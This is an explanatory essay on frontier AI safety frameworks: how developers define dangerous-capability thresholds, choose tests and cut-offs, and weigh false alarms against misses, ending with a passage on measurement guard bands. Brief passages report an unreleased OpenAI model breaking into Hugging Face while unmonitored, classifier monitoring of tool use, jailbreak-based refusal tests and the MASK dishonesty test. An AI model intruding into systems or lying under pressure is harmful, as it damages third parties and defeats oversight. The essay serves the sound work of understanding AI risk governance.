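# How thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities are chosen, and by whom, when the developer pays for false alarms

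## What capability thresholds are and what they trigger

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI model's developer has promised stronger safety measures. Developers usually describe the level in words, for example as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, to break into well-defended computer systems without human help, or to do AI research well enough to speed up development of the next model. They publish these promises in a policy generally called a frontier safety framework ("frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day). The policy lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

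Companies give the document different names. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the dangers that came up most often. METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's policy, which covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

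### One commitment, from test to safeguard

The main part of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a certain capability, the company will take certain measures before going any further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for each danger it tracks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes both definitions. A model at the lower level, High, could significantly worsen an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI promises security controls while it develops such a model and robust safeguards before it releases it. A model at the upper level, Critical, could open a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. For a Critical model, OpenAI promises the safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

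Nobody can test directly for "a new route to severe harm", so developers use indicators, which are tests, trials or surveys whose results stand in for the described ability. The cut-off is the score at which the developer treats the threshold as reached, or possibly reached. OpenAI first applied the Critical level in the summer of 2026, to a model called Astra. In early August, OpenAI's internal evaluations showed a marked advance in Astra's coding and cyber skills. After considering these results alongside expert assessments, the company announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability. A rule-out is a finding that the evidence is strong enough to say a model has not reached a threshold.

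OpenAI started acting on the threshold before it had firmly concluded that Astra met it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused work on Astra and, from 7 August, monitored all the model's use of software tools with classifiers meant to raise an alert within half an hour of worrying activity. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without anyone guiding each step. That capability met the threshold, and OpenAI accepted that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

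Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold below each of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. A model should trigger the alert when it might reach the Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. Staff and outside experts then examine the model more closely, and the company draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from that level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too low to begin with, but it leaves the company to decide whether to change a threshold that its own model has just triggered.

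The measures range from modest to drastic. Tighter security protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR found commitments to protect the weights in eleven of the twelve policies. All twelve include measures for the model in use. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter out misuse, watch for suspicious activity, or release the model to fewer users. Google DeepMind counts the scope of a deployment among the factors that can reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

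The most drastic response a threshold can trigger is a halt. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine policies and conditions for halting development in eight. The count of eight relies partly on a version of Anthropic's policy that has since been rewritten, so it may no longer hold. Developers do sometimes halt work. Constantin reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold.

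Companies also differ in when the measures apply. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards only before external release, not for internal use or further development. OpenAI's Critical level applies earlier, and by November 2026 the company was describing protections for every stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests (checks on whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and close monitoring when staff use the model, and added protection against misuse at release.

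### Compute, capability and risk

Developers and lawmakers can set thresholds for capability, for the computing power used in training, or for risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that each is suited to a different stage.

Compute comes first because a developer can measure it easily and forecast it before there is a model to test. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on stricter duties. But compute is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny.

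What a model can do is a better guide to harm than how much compute was used to train it, and it is easier to test than the probability of harm. This is why some proposals call for making capability thresholds the main trigger for safety measures.

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Other industries have used them for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI threshold might state that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. In theory, risk is the ideal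 quantity to set a threshold on because the purpose is to limit harm, but according to the paper, estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable.

Koessler and colleagues propose using a limit on risk to set capability thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is tolerable. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI model's abilities to harm, and look for the ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold. The same risk model should indicate which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit, and crossing the threshold triggers those safeguards. American nuclear regulators already use risk limits in this indirect way. Because the risk estimates are so shaky, they should inform the choice of threshold without determining it.

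Two of the arguments they list for and against setting a limit in advance are in tension. The limit makes it harder for a company with a finished model to persuade itself that the model's risk is acceptable, but it also rewards the company for producing a low estimate of that risk. The company is then tempted to skew the measurement instead of adjusting the limit. Capability thresholds probably have the same problem, because a company can leave the wording of its threshold unchanged for years and still choose which tests to run and how hard to push the model in them.

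In 2024 the paper found no sign that companies had set clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, and said it was unclear whether their capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level. A phrase like "can help a novice" still implies an unstated judgement about how much risk is tolerable. Google DeepMind's 2026 document does include a procedure for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the procedure is a list of considerations with no numerical limit, and the company concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

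### False alarms and misses

A cut-off can go wrong in two directions. One is a false alarm, in which safety measures come into force for a model that lacks the dangerous capability. Suppose a model scores above the cut-off on written questions about viruses, but a novice who followed its advice in a laboratory would get no further than one with a textbook. If the developer delays the release by two months and adds filters that also turn away students and vaccine researchers, these measures do not improve safety.

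A miss occurs when a model has the dangerous capability but does not trigger the measures. OpenAI had something close to one in 2026, when an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. Whether or not the model was above a formal threshold, the safeguard was off because the estimate was too low, which is also how a miss happens.

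That error came to light because there was a victim. Most errors of either kind probably never do. Once a developer has put filters on a model, a year without attacks is equally consistent with the filters having worked and with there having been nothing to filter. Nobody will test which is true by giving the unfiltered model to people who want to carry out an attack. A year without attacks is also weak evidence that a model released without safeguards is safe, because few people attempt a biological weapon in any given year, and one who did might never reveal which software had helped. Developers can run trials with harmless substitutes for the real task, but these are also only indicators, with errors of their own. A company deciding where to put its next cut-off therefore has very little record of how well the last one worked.

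### How the frameworks spread, and which are in force

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to adopt it, on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's first policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind (2024) published its first framework on 17 May 2024.

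Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. As quoted by Koessler and colleagues, the text allowed signatories to base these thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published a policy. That count is now a year old, and at least two of the policies have changed since.

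One of those is Anthropic's. The company announced a third version in February 2026, and the edition in force in December appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes a changelog that dates the first version. OpenAI still uses version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. It said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it does not seem to have published the new version. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate text on its legal duties, which keeps the framework as "the foundation".

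The current version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is 3.1, and the document is dated 17 April 2026. Sources disagree about the date, probably because the company added its note on 3.1 to a 22 September 2025 web post about the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025). The new version had no press release of its own, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis.

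### Who should choose the line

The same newsletter criticises Google DeepMind's framework for relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside. The criticism also applies to OpenAI, which made its own decision on Astra, and to Anthropic, which decided in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected of future models. Zinner (2026) reported Anthropic's decision in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, citing the company's stock-market filing.

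There are decent reasons to let the developer choose the thresholds. It knows the model best, sees it first, and can change a threshold quickly when the evidence changes. It also bears the losses from every false alarm, in delayed releases and idle projects. A missed danger may bring lawsuits and damage its reputation, but much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in where the threshold was set. Competition makes this worse. Google DeepMind points out that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, so a company that holds back alone takes on the full burden for part of the benefit. When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers whether rivals already offer similar abilities with few safeguards.

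Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is too much, though they advise companies to start by experimenting with their own limits. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, has moved some way towards that view. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the proposal would let regulators block a release, or even training, if they found the risk unacceptable. None of this yet settles who should set the thresholds, given that the developers who now set them bear the losses from false alarms but little of the harm from missed dangers.

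## How a described danger is turned into a test score

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to apply stronger safeguards to any model that could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. Seven steps lead from that promise to a decision about a particular model. Staff first settle on a threat scenario, specifying who attacks, by what means and against whom. They then describe the capability that would make the attack more likely and choose an indicator to stand in for it. Next, they try to get the model's best performance on the indicator, a process called elicitation. This produces a score, which they compare with a cut-off, and the company then decides what to do. Each step requires a judgement, usually made by someone who works for the developer.

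Anthropic published both the cut-offs and the scores for its biology tests of Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025, so these tests illustrate the whole process of turning a described danger into a test score.

### From a scenario to a threshold in words

Anthropic had in mind a determined attacker trying to complete the many difficult steps of acquiring a biological agent and turning it into a weapon. As a result, it gave other scenarios less attention. The company ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results.

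The threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Neither "significantly" nor "basic" has an obvious numerical definition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use for this level and found that all three mean roughly the same thing. The wording is still difficult to apply, and in April 2026 Anthropic conceded that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed the company's own threshold.

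Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for help to expert-backed teams working on weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It admitted that many models already give "significant help" if the words are taken at face value, but it considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the text. It kept its latest model below the threshold, following its own sense of the danger rather than the wording.

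"Help" also has to be measured against a baseline. Anthropic compares its models with the internet, which it considers the easiest alternative to reach. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Both choices seem to exclude earlier chatbots. This is important because if a company compared each new model with last year's, every release might look like a small step, even if the models had improved greatly over time.

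### The uplift trial of Claude Opus 4

One of Anthropic's main indicators was a trial of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and could use its extended reasoning and research tool. Two outside firms, Sepal AI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic.

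The control group averaged 25% and the group using Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic calculated as an uplift of 2.53. The group using Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

Anthropic had two cut-offs for this trial. Its threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The company said it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. A written plan is a weak stand-in for an attack, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill. Anthropic still applied similar multiples to the written trial and called this conservative, presumably because a model can improve a plan more easily than it can improve an attack.

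No model could have reached the upper cut-off, an uplift of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have meant an uplift of only 4. Anthropic offered an alternative, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but if that means a gap of 80 points between the groups, it was out of reach too. That left only the lower cut-off of 2.8 within reach, and whether a model reached it depended heavily on the control group's average. If those eight to ten people had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have scored above 2.8.

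The result fell below the cut-off, on the side Anthropic had called acceptable. Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the dangerous capability and released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. Even with a cut-off, people at the company still had to decide how close was too close. Going by this trial alone, a company that stuck to its published number could have released the same model without those safeguards.

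### Other tests, other cut-offs

Anthropic ran several other biology tests on Opus 4, each with its own idea of what a worrying score would be.

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks, carried out by the model with tools | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% counts towards the threshold | 83% on one task, 72% on the other |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |
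| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| Laboratory research questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods, for at least one pathogen | Workable or evasive, never both |
| Creative biology questions | No clear cut-off | 45% on average |

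Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days and gave a written assessment instead of a score. Opus 4 was above the threshold on some of these tests and below it on others, and Anthropic weighed the results together to reach an overall estimate.

The image questions show how a cut-off can stop being useful as models improve. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts' average. Anthropic concluded that the test had saturated, meaning that scores were too high to be informative. That may well be right, since answering questions about viruses is very different from growing one. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the test was too easy or the model had gained part of the dangerous capability.

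The developer also chooses how to score repeated attempts. On the creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it would have scored 0.81 if Anthropic had counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic used the average because it reasoned that an attacker could not tell which answer was right. For the long virology tasks, it reported figures based on the best of five attempts. Both choices are defensible, but either could change whether a model crosses a cut-off.

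Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, ask whether the industry's tests measure a model's potential to help an amateur develop a weapon. Anthropic did not claim to know. The experts it surveyed generally agreed that hands-on laboratory skill matters, but some thought that people overstate it as a barrier. If the experts who thought so are right, a good written plan would help an attacker more than the trial's designers assumed.

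### The biology tests of 2026

By April 2026 Anthropic's policy no longer specified which tests would show that a model had crossed a biological threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that under version 3.2 of the policy, a developer should make "a compelling argument" that the model does not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The choice of evidence has moved to the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards.

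The emphasis has also shifted towards how much models help experts. In a series of trials with experts, Anthropic measured an uplift of 1.82 for Opus 4 (apparently in a separate trial from the one that gave 2.53) and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just short of the 2 it had set in advance as a warning sign. It then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. With so few participants and no confidence intervals, the rise and the dip could both be noise.

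The virology uplift trial of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, recorded critical failures as well as scores. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. In a test of modelling and designing biological sequences, developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of the human participants. Anthropic considers a high score necessary but not sufficient for crossing its upper threshold. The older virology and DNA-screening tests are still in use.

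### Two ways to word a cyber threshold

The three companies describe a similar danger for biology, but their cyber thresholds differ in kind. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can produce working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal.

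The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has one cyber threshold. A model crosses it if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale".

A model that could break into a reasonably well-defended company's network on its own would meet OpenAI's definition of High as soon as tests demonstrated this, because it would automate an attack from start to finish. Google DeepMind's analysts would still have to estimate how much more damage attackers would do with the model than without generative AI. Criminal gangs may already be able to get into more networks than they have time to exploit, and be held back instead by negotiating ransoms and laundering the money. In that case, the model would lead to more break-ins but little more damage, and it would stay below Google DeepMind's threshold.

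OpenAI's wording is easier to test than Google DeepMind's but further from what people are worried about. OpenAI made most of its judgement about harm when it wrote its definition, while Google DeepMind has to make that judgement each time it assesses a model, possibly with a finished product waiting for release. Google DeepMind's wording used to be more concrete. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that the previous version had two separate cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks, which the company merged into the present sentence.

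Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy called the danger potentially serious but put off defining a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues show the effect of this in April 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic released models with strong hacking skills. One test uses a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI classed it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but without a cyber threshold, this triggered no commitment in Anthropic's policy.

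### xAI's two numbers

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, did put numerical limits in its framework. The version of August 2025 set two conditions for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary from the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes both limits and dismisses them as close to meaningless.

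These two numbers may no longer be current policy. xAI (2025) issued a new version of the policy on 30 December to comply with California's law on frontier AI, and xAI (2026) issued another that took effect on 30 June.

Both limits measure how a model behaves rather than what it is able to do. The answer rate tests how often a model refuses harmful queries. For its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI measured such a rate by putting thousands of these queries to the model in several languages and having another model grade the replies. It repeated the test with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. A model with expert knowledge of weapons would pass such a test if it refused 96% of the time, and one that knew nothing about them would fail if it answered anyway.

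For a capable model, 1 in 20 is also a lenient limit. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who rephrased a question 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model might reliably refuse the worst questions while answering milder ones, but nobody can tell from an average over all queries whether it does. The framework also didn't specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, as the AI Lab Watch commentary points out, and the two rates could be very different.

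MASK consists of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of cases in which the model knowingly makes a false statement, according to the *MASK* page on LLM Stats, a site that tracks test results. xAI used this rate as an indicator for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Honesty surely has some bearing on that danger, but it is much harder to see why a dishonesty rate of 49% should be acceptable and 51% should not.

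xAI seems to have set this limit aside when it became inconvenient. The company said that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, posed no serious concern because it did not expect wide use of the model as a general assistant. The limit as written had no exception for programming models. Stelling and colleagues describe an earlier change that is more troubling. A draft of the framework contained capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber. The final version, published in August, left them out.

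xAI does assess capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has one part on behaviour and another on what the model could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues want to make thresholds comparable across companies by expressing misuse risks in a single unit, expected harm. (For AI research they use the speed of progress instead.) For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

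expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They do this once for a world without AI assistance and once for a world with it. The difference, added up over all types of attack, is the harm attributable to AI.

Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from ransomware attacks on large companies. They assume that without AI there would be 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, and that each success would cost $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. They then suppose that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, open to the public, leads to another 5,000 attempts a year. These succeed 60% of the time and cost the same $4 million each, which adds $12 billion. If the developer instead restricted the model to vetted customers, they assume that exposure for this type of attack would fall to 0.9% of the public level, which would reduce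 the added harm to about $108 million.

The 60% success rate comes from Mythos Preview completing 6 of 10 runs on the simulated network, and applying it to ransomware assumes that real criminals would succeed against real companies just as often. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, and got 8.4%. With that figure, the extra ransomware harm would be about $1.7 billion, a seventh of the original estimate. They acknowledge the difference but don't resolve it.

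The paper estimates the added harm from public release at $67.9 billion a year across ten types of attack. It compares this with the $1 billion in damage at which California and New York laws define a risk as catastrophic, although California's threshold applies to a single incident rather than a year.

They call the calibration a first pass, for several reasons. The whole calculation scales with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the numbers for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the breakdown is not independent evidence. The effects of restricting access are their own assumptions. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from AI that helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from phishing, email fraud and other common crime,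 the total would fall to about $31 billion.

The only conclusion they are prepared to defend across the whole range is that publicly releasing such a model would cause more than $1 billion in harm. But by their own calculation, even a model that never completes the simulated attack would add about $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from low-skill, high-volume crime. That is almost fifty times the $1 billion reference line, so the line is not much use for telling dangerous models from ordinary ones.

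Perhaps for this reason, the trigger they propose does not depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the simulated attack was distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and the number of runs fixed in advance. They would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky run would not trigger the rule. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, one success is enough to put the lower end above zero. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes the attack one time in twenty would fail every one of ten runs about 60% of the time.

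### Why biology gets no number

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so researchers can check their estimates against breach reports and crime surveys. For biological attacks, they lack data on all three quantities in the formula. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often the full sequence succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate an imagined attacker's chance of getting through each stage, but they have no outcomes to check those estimates against.

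Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Existing tests mostly cover planning and parts of the design work, where models already do well. The main barriers are obtaining materials, preparing the agent and delivering it, and tests provide little information about them. A large improvement in planning may therefore leave the overall chance of success very low.

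That is only partly reassuring. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all the other stages. A model that raises the first chance to 90% raises the overall chance from 3 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. The attack would still almost certainly fail, but the expected harm would triple. An attacker who has several ways through a stage will do better than multiplying the probabilities implies. Anterola and colleagues also cite evidence that laboratory automation and biological design tools are weakening the later barriers.

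One proposal for a biological threshold would have experts estimate a model's uplift at each stage of an attack, with ranges of uncertainty, and then combine the estimates in a simulation. The threshold might apply if overall uplift passed a multiple set in advance, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, provided that the uplift came from the later stages. Nobody has yet published an exercise like this that covers every stage, starts from an explicit baseline and has been checked across companies. The nearest equivalents are all incomplete. In 2024, for example, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared attack plans by teams with and without a chatbot and found no significant difference, but it graded whole plans and not separate stages.

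### How well companies justify their thresholds

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, and the median was 18%. OpenAI scored highest on analysing risk and setting thresholds at 28%, and the median was 17%.

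None of the twelve companies stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not say what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. No company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and eight scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. No company showed that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk within its limit. Google DeepMind scored highest on that point, with 50%, for explaining how its security levels relate to particular threats.

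Some of this may reflect a lack of methods more than a lack of effort. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and thresholds. An AI company could imitate the risk committees and auditors that other industries have long had, but those industries have no established way to measure how much a chatbot helps someone trying to poison people.

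The scores need careful interpretation. SaferAI's researchers helped devise the criteria, which they describe as aspirational. They gave credit for stating a threshold whether or not it was a good one, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything. Some individual scores are also debatable. Stelling and colleagues say that no company specified a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, but xAI's 1 in 20 seems to qualify.

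They also looked only at the frameworks, so they gave Anthropic no credit for the cut-offs of 2.8 and 5 in its system card. They reasoned that a framework commits a company for the future, while a system card may record only what it did for one model. Anthropic's own tests support this. Its lower cut-off was 2.8 in the May 2025 trial with novices, but by that November the figure it watched for in trials with experts was 2.

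## Whether capability can be measured as reliably as temperature or pressure

A metal container has a physical limit, the pressure at which it bursts, and a laboratory can find that limit by pumping in water until the metal splits. A gauge shows the pressure in kilopascals, a unit that means the same thing in every laboratory. Technicians can check the gauge against a reference instrument of known accuracy, and a second gauge on the same pipe should nearly agree with the first. They can also state how far off a reading is likely to be.

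Most dependable physical limits have a unit, a reference standard, instruments that give repeatable readings and a stated uncertainty. Many also mark a real change in the thing measured. AI test scores fall short on all of these counts, even when they are reported to two decimal places, as with an uplift of 2.53. The most serious problem is that testers can't always say which quantity a score measures.

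### How thermometers got their fixed points

Thermometers also once lacked a common standard. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that their makers each used their own, "without any agreement or reference to one another". The quotation comes from NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book of the same name by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang.

Thermometer makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, so that anyone could mark them on a scale. The temperature at which water boils depends on air pressure, and water can also become hotter than its normal boiling point without boiling. Before anyone could use boiling as a standard, they had to find the conditions that kept it steady. In 1776, more than eighty years after Halley's complaint, the Royal Society in London appointed a committee to standardize thermometry, according to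 Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

Two good fixed points did not settle how to mark the scale between them. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and compared the temperature he calculated with the reading on a mercury thermometer. On a scale with 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, an equal mixture should have been at 40, but the mercury read 38.6, according to the NYU notes. Air and alcohol thermometers were rival candidates for showing the true temperature. De Luc's calculation was also open to question, because it assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree anywhere on the scale. Nobody could check that assumption without a thermometer they already trusted.

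Chang calls the solution epistemic iteration. People start with a rough standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The NYU notes mention an old demonstration of this. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt, but when a thermometer shows a single temperature for the bowl, they now conclude that their hands are wrong.

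The poor state of AI testing doesn't prove that capability can't be measured. AI testing may be where thermometry was in Halley's time. But thermometer makers had most of a century to work on the problem, and their water behaved the same way from year to year. AI developers release new models every few months, and a test that was hard for one model may be too easy for its successor.

### A pressure limit and its guard band

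Even a good gauge has some error, so engineers distinguish between the limit on a container's true strength and the reading they will accept. The gap between the two is called a guard band. JCGM 106, a guide by a joint committee of international measurement bodies, explains how to set one. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) published it as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

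In one of its examples, a container must withstand at least 490 kilopascals. It bursts at a measured 509.7, with a standard uncertainty (roughly, the typical size of the error) of 8.6. The distance from the limit, in units of uncertainty, is:

(509.7 − 490) ÷ 8.6 ≈ 2.3

If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 99% chance that the container met the requirement.

If the buyer accepts any reading of 490 or more, a container that reads exactly 490 passes with only an even chance of being strong enough. A guard band raises the required reading, commonly by twice the standard uncertainty. Here that is 17.2, so a container would have to read at least 507.2. At that reading, the chance that it is too weak falls to 2.3%. The container that read 509.7 still passes, but one that read 500 would fail despite having about an 88% chance of being strong enough.

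The guide calls the chance of accepting a bad item consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one producer's risk, after the party who usually bears the cost. With a given instrument, reducing one risk increases the other. In another example, a machine makes 100 electrical resistors, of which 90 meet the specification. With a small guard band, the inspector accepts 84, only one of which is bad, but seven of the 16 rejected resistors are good.

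For an AI developer, a false alarm corresponds to producer's risk and a miss to consumer's risk. When a buyer and a seller agree to do without a guard band, OIML calls this "shared risk", because both have accepted the consequences of a wrong decision. Unlike the buyer, the people an AI-assisted attack would harm have not agreed to accept those consequences.

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. Suppose the police use a radar with an uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only if the radar measures about 107 km/h or more, which gives the driver the benefit of the doubt. A frontier safety framework involves the same choice. If it requires safeguards unless the developer can rule a capability out, the guard band lies below the threshold. If it requires them only once there is firm evidence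 of the capability, the guard band lies above the threshold and the developer gets the benefit of the doubt.

Anthropic used something like a guard band when it judged that Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was too close to the cut-off of 2.8, but it did not calculate how wide the margin should be. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also look like guard bands, but their main purpose is to allow for progress before the next assessment, not for measurement error.

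Calculating a margin for an AI test would be difficult. The methods in JCGM 106 apply to an item with one measurable property that has an "essentially unique true value". They also assume that the laboratory has corrected for any known bias in its readings. AI test scores often meet neither condition.

### One model with two scores

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The test does not measure a dangerous capability, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published unusually full results.

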